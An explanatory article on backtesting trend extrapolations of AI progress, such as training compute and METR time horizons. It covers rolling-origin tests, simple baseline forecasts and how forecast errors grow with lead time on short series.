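# Backtesting extrapolations of AI trends: hold-out and rolling-origin tests on short series

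## What is being tested, and on what data

A backtest checks a forecasting method against events that have already happened. The tester picks a past date, hides all later data, lets the method forecast from what remains, and compares the forecast with the hidden data. In the study of AI progress, the method is usually trend extrapolation, in which an analyst fits a curve to a past series, such as the amount of computation developers use to train their largest models, and extends it to predict future values. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count trend extrapolation among the main ways of forecasting advanced AI. Backtests partly make up for the field's shortage of forecasts old enough to have come true or failed, which they also note.

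### Straight lines in logarithms

Most AI trend lines are exponentials. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm follows a straight line: log₂ y = a + b·t, where y is the quantity, t is the date in years, a is the intercept and b is the slope. The slope is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. For example, a quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

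Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, extrapolated the trend in a measure devised at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. They found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or grown about 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there would take six and a half doublings, or about 3.7 years at the same pace. Their own extrapolation put the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Because o3 was above the fitted line, counting from o3 gives an earlier date than extending the line, so choosing between the two starting points is already a choice of forecasting method.

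A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, because curves that agree over the observed years can diverge soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fits four growth curves to the research organisation's estimates for 2010 to May 2024: a plain exponential, one whose growth rate changes at some date, one with a sudden break, and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. None of the other three clearly beat the plain exponential. The plain exponential implies growth of 4.1-fold a year, while the curve with a change of rate implies 5.6-fold a year for the recent period. Over three years, those rates compound to about 70-fold and 170-fold.

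This problem is worse for an S-shaped curve. Its early part looks like an exponential, so an analyst who has seen only that part can fit it well and learn almost nothing about where growth will stop. On its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its own data, because small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings.

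A good fit is even easier to get on a short series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to predict METR's time horizons from other test results. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gave an R² of 0.97 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, with a maximum of 1). An index they built from 38 tests reached only 0.85. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues say the small number of points may explain the higher figure.

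### The basic terms, on an invented series

Suppose someone measures a quantity every January and finds 10 in 2021, 20 in 2022, 40 in 2023, 80 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. A tester pretends that it is January 2023. That date is the forecast origin, the date at which a forecaster makes a forecast or pretends to make it. The forecaster may use only data known by then, which here are 10, 20 and 40.

A straight line passes through the logarithms of all three numbers, so the in-sample fit, which is how closely a model matches the data it was fitted to, is perfect. The line implies doubling every year and gives 160 for January 2025. The lead time, from the forecast origin to the date forecast, is two years. The true value is 120, so the forecast is a third too high, an error the in-sample fit did not reveal.

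This is a backtest, or pseudo-out-of-sample test. The 2024 and 2025 values already existed when the tester designed it, and the tester withheld them from the fit. In a genuine out-of-sample test, the forecaster publishes a forecast before anyone knows the outcome and scores it afterwards. For example, a line fitted to all five points gives 480 for January 2027, which the forecaster would have to publish before that date. Publishing first matters because someone who already knows that growth slowed in 2025 can unintentionally choose a method that happens to handle slowdowns.

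### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI publishes the largest public collection of estimates. Its database, described in *AI models*, covers more than 3,500 models since 1950, but many lack a compute figure. Epoch AI had estimates for 98 notable models when it first analysed the trend in 2022, and for 333 by May 2024. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a recognised test, was highly cited, was historically important or was widely used.

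Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, and Epoch AI then estimates it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the methods. One multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by the share of that speed they reach in practice. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on one type of chip; at a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% of that speed in practice, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Another method counts operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. When details are scarce, Epoch AI can also infer compute from a model's test scores. It advises analysts to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because they are already based on scores.

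Epoch AI grades each estimate by its 90% interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) is graded "Speculative". Its central estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the interval runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. A factor of 31 is about two and a half years of growth at the trend rate of fourfold a year.

With hundreds of models, much of this noise averages out. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Its estimate for the period after February 2022 alone was similar, at 4.4-fold, but the interval was 1.5 to 11.8. A backtest usually has to use periods about as short as the second one.

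Analysts often care only about the largest models. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, though another version of its database page sets the limit at five. The choice hardly affects the trend, because every cut-off from five to twenty gives growth of between 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold a year. Single models can matter more. Including the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than their contemporaries, lowers estimated growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's more recent figure is about fivefold a year, with Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

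### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Developers publish scores for their own models, and outside groups such as Epoch AI run tests and collect results. Ho and colleagues analysed 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is an average of only about 35 scores per benchmark, and fewer still belong to models that set a record.

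A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shape over time, staying near the floor while the tasks are too hard, then climbing steeply and flattening near the top. A straight line fitted to the climb will eventually forecast a score above 100%, and a line fitted before the climb will forecast almost no progress. Ho and colleagues found it hard to estimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet scored well on them. The useful part of the curve is also short. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Ho and colleagues mention cases of a few months.

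Benchmark scores are noisy for several reasons. Outside results often come from different set-ups, with different software around the model, so two scores on one benchmark may not be comparable. Faulty questions can keep the highest achievable score below 100%, and guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question.

One way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and model the score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and the path was close to a straight line even though the method uses no dates. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities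 Index. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The index gives a tester a longer series, but it relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model.

### METR time horizons

METR publishes the third kind of series. Its staff time skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run each model several times on the same tasks, and fit a curve for its chance of success:

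p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. Each time horizon summarizes hundreds of runs but gives only one data point for a trend.

The original paper by Kwa and colleagues used 12 frontier models and 4 near-frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the team tested the closest models still available and plotted them at the original models' release dates. By January 2026, METR had estimates for 33 models.

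One of the paper's main authors at METR puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. METR first gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulated METR data in October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper bounds are so high because METR has few long tasks on which such models might fail.

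These errors are correlated across models. If the task set contains easy tasks, every model's measured time horizon is too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's value, and a test that compares models is also partly protected from these shared errors.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Rapid growth between 2 and 30 minutes may partly reflect the scale, and a backtest that starts or ends in that range will attribute this effect to the forecasting method.

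METR warns on its page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used up to May 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

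### Five awkward features

All three kinds of series share five features that make them hard to test.

- They have few points. Epoch AI fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models and got growth of 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0 to 62.6; METR's first hint that progress had sped up in 2024 rested on six models, as the commentary *METR Time Horizons* points out.
- The points fall on uneven dates, because companies release models when it suits them and evaluators measure what they have time for. METR added two models on 20 February 2026 and no more until 10 April, and in May it still had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.
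- The analyst often tests a record series, the subset of models that were the best so far when they came out, and the rule for picking it can change the answer. From the same data Epoch AI got growth of 3.7-fold a year under its old rule for large models and 5.3-fold under its top-ten rule.
- Measurement error affects the outcome as well as the data behind the forecast. If the "true" value may be wrong by a factor of two, a single comparison cannot separate a good forecast from one that misses by half as much again.
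- The publishers revise their numbers later. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new task set in January and corrected a statistical mistake in March, while Epoch AI's check of FrontierMath fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### The steps of a backtest

To test such a series, a tester first chooses one or more forecast origins and splits the data by date. The tester then makes the forecast that the trend line would have given at each origin, along with forecasts from simpler methods, such as assuming that nothing changes. Next, the tester scores every forecast against what happened, in units that can be compared across series, and checks whether the stated uncertainty was about right. If one method does better, the tester asks whether its lead could be due to chance, since there are few forecasts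 and many of them overlap. Finally, the tester checks whether the choice of models, starting point, curve, or data version depended on hindsight.

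## Splitting a short series by date

The simplest backtest, called a fixed-origin test, uses a single forecast origin and holds out all the data after it. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that this suits forecasting competitions because the organisers never disclose the hold-out to the entrants.

With a single series, one origin gives only one forecast for each lead time, so the result may depend on conditions at that date. An outlier or a sudden shift in level can let a poor model beat a better one, according to R Project documentation. For instance, a test with its only origin at the end of 2023 would mostly measure how each method copes with the faster growth in METR's time horizons from 2024 onwards. Averaging errors over a long hold-out can also hide that a method forecasts well one month ahead but badly two years ahead.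 Hansen and Timmermann (2012) report in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* that results depend on where the tester splits the series, and that they found no guidance on where to split it.

The choice of test can change how well a model appears to perform, as a case from air-pollution forecasting shows. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compares XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, with SARIMA, a classical statistical model with a seasonal pattern. In a test with one split, XGBoost beat the no-change forecast, which repeats the last value, at every lead time. When the test moved the origin forward month by month, SARIMA beat XGBoost at every lead time. This is one case study, but it had far more data than any AI series.

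### Rolling origins

A rolling-origin test repeats the backtest from successive forecast origins. Tashman (2000) compared ways of running out-of-sample tests and recommended rolling origins for individual series, with several test periods and the model refitted at each origin.

An early example is Armstrong and Grohman's *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (1972), which tested three ways of forecasting the distance that paying passengers flew on US domestic airlines. With data up to 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. Then they added the true figure for 1963 and forecast 1964 to 1968, and so on until they had added the figure for 1967. This gave 21 forecasts for each method. The average error was 19.3% for an extrapolation of the past ten years' growth, 28.1% for the US aviation authority's expert forecasts, and 5.8% for a model that used fares,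 incomes, travel speed and safety.

Armstrong and Grohman made these forecasts after 1968, so they could have known how the market had developed. They argued that this would not seriously contaminate their model because they were not experts in air travel. People who backtest AI trends can rarely make the same argument, since most have followed the field closely.

The general procedure has four settings: the first origin, the lead times, the window and the step.

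1. Choose the first origin, late enough for the method to have something to fit.
2. Choose the lead times, such as 6, 12 and 24 months.
3. Choose the window, which is either all the data up to the origin or only the most recent stretch of a fixed length.
4. Fit the method to the data in the window and to nothing else.
5. Forecast at every lead time for which the outcome already exists, and store each error with its origin and its lead time.
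6. Move the origin forward by one step, for example six months. Add the values that have become known, fit the method again and make new forecasts.
7. Stop when no later value remains to score.

Tashman calls the refitting in step 6 recalibration. He distinguishes it from updating, where the tester feeds new data into a model but keeps its old coefficients. Armstrong and Grohman only updated their model of fares and incomes, whose coefficients came from data up to 1962. Refitting a trend line takes almost no work, and a real forecaster would do it, so a backtest should too.

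### Expanding and fixed-length windows

With an expanding window, the fit at each origin uses all the data up to that point. With a fixed-length window, the oldest values drop out as new ones come in. Armstrong and Grohman's extrapolation, for example, used growth from 1952 to 1962 at the first origin and from 1953 to 1963 at the next. Both Hewamalage and colleagues and *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) favour the expanding window for short series because it uses all the data. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe a compromise for short series, in which the window expands until it holds enough data and then keeps a constant length.

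The choice between an expanding and a rolling window matters when growth has changed pace. In its January 2026 data, METR found that time horizons doubled every 196 days over the full period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over one year, these rates give growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold. An expanding window always includes the slow early years, so its forecasts will lag if the speed-up is real. A rolling window of one or two years adapts quickly, but it contains so few models that two or three lucky releases can look like a new trend. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Inoue and Rossi, 2011) develops tests whose results do not depend on a single window length. With a series of a dozen models, a tester can at least run both kinds of window and report both results.

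### How many forecasts a short series gives

Rolling origins produce many forecasts from few data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), a study of technology costs, uses a rule that makes the count easy to work out. The method needs m yearly changes before its first forecast, which takes m + 1 yearly values, and it then forecasts every later year in the data. If the series has T values, the first origin is year m + 1 and the last is year T − 1, which makes T − m − 1 origins. The first origin gives T − m − 1 forecasts, the next gives one fewer, and the last gives one. The total is

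(T − m − 1) + … + 2 + 1 = (T − m − 1)(T − m)/2.

The study normally sets m to 5, so a 15-year series gives nine origins and 45 forecasts. The formula also reproduces Armstrong and Grohman's count of 6 × 7/2 = 21 forecasts, since their extrapolation used 17 yearly values, from 1952 to 1968, and needed ten year-to-year changes.

Most of the 45 forecasts overlap. Suppose the series jumps between years 10 and 11. The jump affects every forecast made in years 6 to 10 for years 11 to 15, which is 25 of the 45. The errors from a single technology are therefore not independent, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* acknowledges, and a tester who treats them as 45 separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident about which method is better. There are also few forecasts at long lead times, with nine made one year ahead but only one made nine years ahead.

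Pooling many series helps. *How predictable is technological progress* (2015) scales each technology's errors by its volatility, then combines them across technologies at the same lead time. Pooling helps less in AI because the same few models set the records on many benchmarks. If a developer releases an unusually strong model, a dozen benchmark series jump in the same week.

### Why random splits leak the future

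A short series gives few independent forecasts, so a tester may be tempted to use k-fold cross-validation, the standard method in machine learning, which uses every value for both fitting and testing. The tester shuffles the data, divides them into, say, five parts, fits the method to four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test once.

In a time series, however, a random split usually puts some later values in the fit and some earlier ones in the test. The invented series from the introduction ran 10, 20, 40, 80 and 120 from 2021 to 2025. Suppose the tester hides only the 2024 value and fits a line to the logarithms of the other four. The series doubled every year up to 2024, but the line rises by only 0.89 doublings a year because the fit includes the 2025 slowdown, which no forecaster in 2023 could have known about. The task is also easier than forecasting,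 since the hidden value lies between two known ones.

Purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from the few values just before it, can be an exception to splitting by date. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for these models if their errors are uncorrelated. The data for such a model are short runs of consecutive values, such as two predictors and the value that followed them. If the errors are uncorrelated, the model has already captured whatever links one run to the next, so a later run helps to estimate the coefficients but carries no further information about the error on an earlier run. In the paper's experiments, k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with a hold-out at the end of the series.

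Hewamalage and colleagues advise k-fold cross-validation for short series, where the first windows of a rolling-origin test would be tiny. The tester must check the errors for leftover correlation and, if the series is not stationary (its statistical behaviour changes over time), first transform it until it is. Lusompa (2025) shows in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that cross-validation on time series is still biased in general, even when the errors can't be predicted from the past. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues add in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* that results proved for large samples don't account for how much chance affects the scores in small ones.

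AI trend lines mostly fall outside the exception, because a trend regression predicts from the date and the series keeps growing without settling around any level. A tester could convert the series into growth rates and cross-validate those, but METR's three doubling times suggest that the growth rate has changed, and uneven gaps between releases make some growth rates less reliable than others. The review *Forecasting* (2020) acknowledges that rolling origins use data inefficiently and may not be feasible with small amounts. Splitting by date still seems better for a trend that people want to extend into the future, and a tester with enough data for only three out-of-sample forecasts should report just those.

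Even a split by date can leak later information into the training data if the tester prepares the whole series before splitting it. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), a study of COVID-19 in Ontario, repeated all data preparation and tuning at each origin, using only earlier data. This is harder with AI data. Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model include being highly cited, which nobody can know on the day of release. A backtest from a 2020 origin that uses today's list of notable models therefore starts from a selection that a forecaster in 2020 could not have made.

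### Holding out tasks instead of dates

Some tests hide part of the data without hiding any dates. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen cross-validated their revised time horizons over METR's tasks, which METR sorts into 79 families of similar tasks. They divided the families into five parts, fitted their statistical models to four parts and predicted how often each AI model would succeed on the tasks in the fifth. Keeping families whole matters because fitting to a task similar to a hidden one would make the hidden one easier to predict.

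In this design every AI model, old or new, appears in both the fit and the test. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to plot the results. Their revised curves predicted success better than METR's method did, which is evidence that the curves measure each model's ability more accurately. The comparison is not evidence about whether the trend will continue, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

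A test of the trend has to exclude all runs by models released after the origin. In Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, all 26 models share one fitted curve that converts human time into difficulty, so runs by models from 2026 influence the time horizons of models from 2023. Backtesting a trend on these estimates would require refitting the curve at each origin, using only the models released by then.

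### Choosing origins for AI series

Textbook procedures are designed for series with a value for every month or year, but AI series have gaps. The tester can set forecast origins by the calendar, such as every 1 January and 1 July, or by release, using each new record as the origin for forecasting the next.

Origins set by release use every record and never produce an empty test, but they assume that the forecaster knows when the next record will arrive, much as the experience-curve study assumed that future production was known. They also end every test when the record has just risen, so the no-change forecast is always too low, even if progress nearly stopped for a year between the two records.

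Calendar origins avoid both drawbacks and give round lead times, such as 6 or 12 months. But a test window may contain no new record. Dropping such windows biases the test towards methods that forecast growth, because it keeps only the periods in which progress happened. It is better to score the forecast against the record that stands on the target date. If the best time horizon was 100 minutes on 1 January and nobody beat it by 1 July, the value for 1 July is 100 minutes. Interpolating between the records before and after that date would leak data from a record that did not yet exist.

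When forecasts are scored against the standing record, a trend fitted only to new records tends to be too high. Suppose a new record arrives every six months and each is exactly twice the last. An exponential trend fitted to the records matches each one on its release date, then climbs while the standing record stays flat, so the standing record is on average half a doubling below the trend. If forecasts will be scored against the standing record, a tester should therefore fit the trend to the standing record on regular dates.

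An empty window can also mean that nobody took a measurement, since METR measures some models late and skips others. *Personalized Online Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rolling-origin design with a gap between the fitting data and the test data. For AI series, the gap could represent the reporting delay. If figures usually appear two months after release, the fit at a July origin should include only models released by May.

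If origins are only a month apart, the test may count nearly the same forecast several times. METR's time-horizon record may stand for several months, and all the origins in that period then have the same data.

### A worked series

The table gives time horizons and 95% intervals, in minutes, for five models from METR's January 2026 estimates. It omits the records in between to keep the calculations short.

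| Model | Release date | Time horizon | 95% interval | Days since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 | 713 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 113 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 109 |

The origins are the release dates of the second, third and fourth models, and each origin gives one forecast, for the next model. The window expands, so each forecast is fitted to all the models released up to its origin.

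| Forecast origin | Models in the window | Model to forecast | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 1.7 months |
| 16 April 2025 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | GPT-5 | 3.7 months |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 months |

Forecasting every later model from every origin would give six forecasts. Forecasting only the next model from each origin gives three, and their periods do not overlap. These three are not fully independent, because o3 is the outcome of the first forecast and the latest data point for the second. If METR's estimate for o3 is too high, a method that starts from the last value will seem to forecast too low the first time and too high the second. The measurement error is large enough to matter, because the interval for GPT-5 contains the estimates for both o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

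At the first origin, the window holds only two points. A straight line passes through both exactly, so the fit gives no estimate of the forecast error. The points are almost two years apart, and GPT-4 stays in the expanding window at every origin.

The series also breaks the rule that a forecaster may use only data known at the origin. METR did not publish its first time horizons until March 2025, after the first origin, and the values in the table come from a task set it introduced in January 2026. On the earlier task set, GPT-4's time horizon was 5.4 minutes instead of 3.5. The choice of task set also affects which models count as records. On the earlier set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 173 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5. METR did not estimate its time horizon again on the new set.

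## The simple forecasts to beat, and how fast their errors grow

A tester usually compares a forecasting method with simple rules that anyone could have applied at the forecast origin. When a series grows quickly, the no-change forecast is easy to beat, because any method that predicts growth will beat it for as long as growth continues. The drift forecast is much harder to beat. It already includes the average past growth, so a method that beats it must have captured something more.

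### Five forecasting rules

In the formulas below, y is the base-2 logarithm of the series, so an increase of one unit is a doubling. The first known value is y₁ at date t₁, the latest is yₙ at date tₙ, and L is the lead time. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the invented series 10, 20, 40, 80 and 120, with a forecast origin of January 2025 and a lead time of two years.

| Rule | Forecast of y for date tₙ + L | Forecast for January 2027 |
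|---|---|---|
| No change | yₙ | 120 |
| Drift | yₙ + L(yₙ − y₁)/(tₙ − t₁) | 416 |
| Trend regression | a + b(tₙ + L), fitted to all known values | 480 |
| Regression on recent data | a + b(tₙ + L), fitted to the last few values (here three) | 378 |
| Damped trend | yₙ + g(φ + φ² + … + φᴸ), with φ between 0 and 1 (here 0.8) | 294 |

The slope of the drift forecast depends only on the first and last data points. It is the average of the yearly changes, which add up to the last value minus the first because the values in between cancel out.

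A trend regression uses every point. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the data. Its slope is b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² and its intercept is a = ȳ − b·t̄, where a bar marks an average. A regression on recent data applies the same formulas to only the latest points. How many points to include matters a great deal for METR's time horizons, because their growth seems to have sped up.

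In a damped trend, each period adds a fraction φ of the growth in the period before, starting from the current growth per period, g (here the drift slope). Total forecast growth cannot exceed gφ/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.8, that limit is four years of growth at the current rate, so the forecast for the invented series levels off at 1,440. The method gives the drift forecast when φ is 1 and the no-change forecast when φ is 0.

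### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

The trend regression and the drift forecast both assume steady growth in logarithms. They differ in what they assume about departures from it, which statisticians call shocks. The model behind a trend regression is

yₜ = a + b·t + eₜ,

where eₜ is a new random error each year that has no effect on later years. The model behind the drift forecast is a random walk with drift,

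yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's shock. Each value builds on the one before, so after t years the series equals y₀ + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far.

Suppose a company releases a model one doubling above the trend line. A regression on time treats the excess as temporary and forecasts that the next release will be back on the line, while a random walk treats it as permanent and forecasts growth from the higher level.

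A trend regression therefore starts its forecast from the fitted line, while a drift forecast starts from the last measured value. In the invented series, the line passes through 135 in January 2025, when the measured value was 120. Part of the growth from 120 to 480 is therefore a return to the line.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, started their forecast of solar electricity costs from the fitted trend line. Costs had risen in the last years of their data, partly because materials had become more expensive, so their forecast for the next year was far below the latest observed cost. They chose this starting point to match how earlier writers had presented these trends, and they also found that it gave more stable errors.

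J. Doyne Farmer, a co-author of that paper, and François Lafond later chose the random walk in *How predictable is technological progress*. They report that it forecasts better on average, especially at short lead times. A unit-root test is the standard check for whether shocks accumulate, but most of their series were much too short for it to work.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* offers some indirect evidence. An experience curve relates a product's cost to the total quantity produced so far. When the researchers fitted these curves to the levels of cost and total production, about half the fits showed a standard warning sign of spurious regression, in which two series seem related only because both have a trend. They therefore fitted yearly changes instead, as the random walk does.

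AI series probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. An error in measuring one model fades because it has no effect on the next model's true ability. A better training method has a lasting effect because later models can use it too. METR's time horizons can be wrong by a factor of two, which favours starting a forecast from the fitted trend line, because a drift forecast starts from the last value and carries its whole error into the future.

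### How the error of a drift forecast grows

Farmer and Lafond calculated how large the errors of a drift forecast should be if the series is a random walk with drift. They assumed the shocks are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance K² every year. The forecaster estimates the average yearly change from the last m changes and forecasts L years ahead.

1. The true value after L years is the last value, plus L times the true drift μ, plus the sum of L new shocks.
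2. The forecast is the last value plus L times the estimated drift μ̂.
3. The error is the difference between them, L(μ − μ̂) plus the sum of the L new shocks.
4. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the new shocks contribute L·K².
5. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by L multiplies its variance by L², which gives L²·K²/m.
6. The drift estimate uses only past shocks, which are independent of the new ones, so the two variances add up to K²(L + L²/m).

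The first term in step 6 comes from accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. The two are equal when the lead time equals the length of the fitting window, and the second is larger after that. Sampson showed in 1991 that slope error also adds a term to the forecast error variance of a trend regression that grows with the square of the lead time.

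To compare a steady technology with a volatile one, Farmer and Lafond divide each error by K̂, the standard deviation of yearly changes estimated from the same m changes. With few changes, K̂ is sometimes far too small by chance, which makes the ratio very large. The ratio follows a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, and its average square is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The result is

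normalized mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (L + L²/m).

For a lead time of five years, this gives 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 when m = 5 and about 1.12 × (5 + 1.25) = 7 when m = 20. Taking square roots, the typical error is about 4.5 times the usual yearly fluctuation when m = 5 and 2.6 times when m = 20. Solar modules had a yearly fluctuation of about 0.15 in natural logarithms, so their typical error would be a factor of about 2 when m = 5 and about 1.5 when m = 20.

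The formula also shows why a successful test on a long series is little evidence of how a method will do on a short one. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and their prediction intervals contained every value from 2014 to 2018. With 44 yearly changes and a lead time of four years, the formula gives 4.6. For a five-year extrapolation from six years of data, roughly the amount METR had in 2025, it gives 15.

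In a random walk, measuring more models over the same six years would not improve the estimate of the slope, which depends only on the first and last values, but it would improve the estimate of the yearly fluctuation. In practice, extra models also help average out measurement errors, though they are not a substitute for more years of data.

### Tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on yearly technology costs, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They collected 66 series, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals, milk and beer. Many had only 15 or 20 values. They kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant decline in a one-sided test at the 10% level.

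With a window of five yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond could make 8,212 forecasts from their data, and they used the 6,391 with lead times of up to 20 years. Long series supply far more of these forecasts than short ones. For example, American milk prices, with 79 yearly values, account for 1,270 of them, or a fifth. When Farmer and Lafond gave each technology the same weight, they found the same broad pattern.

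The errors grew with lead time at about the rate that the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every lead time, well outside the range that chance would explain. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They changed the model so that each yearly change also includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock:

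yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁.

When θ is positive, shocks reinforce each other and errors are larger. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at all 20 lead times, though only marginally at one year. For m = 5 and a lead time of five years, the approximate formula with this θ gives a normalized error of about 33 instead of 20.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated θ from the series themselves, they got about 0.25, which their tests rejected because it implied errors that were too small. They say that short series give poor estimates of θ and that a single value for all technologies is probably wrong. The extra error could also come from changes in the growth rate, which the model does not include. The growth of errors with lead time is better evidence for the random walk, because adjusting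 θ alone could not easily produce agreement at 20 lead times if the pattern were wrong.

Using the correlation to improve the forecasts reduced errors by only a few per cent, even one year ahead. The correlation is mainly useful for estimating how large a forecast's error may be.

Farmer and Lafond also varied the window length, m. Errors fell as m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant growth rate. This may not hold for AI, where growth appears to have sped up in METR's data.

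The results also come from technologies that improved more slowly than AI. Costs fell fastest for DNA sequencing, at 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, while METR's time horizons have grown at about 1.2 a year on the same scale. Among the 53 series, faster technologies fluctuated more. Extending that relationship to a rate of 1.2 gives a typical yearly shock of a factor of about 2.5. That rate is outside the range of the data, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that forecast errors for AI will be as small as those for chemicals or household goods.

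### What happens when only improving technologies remain

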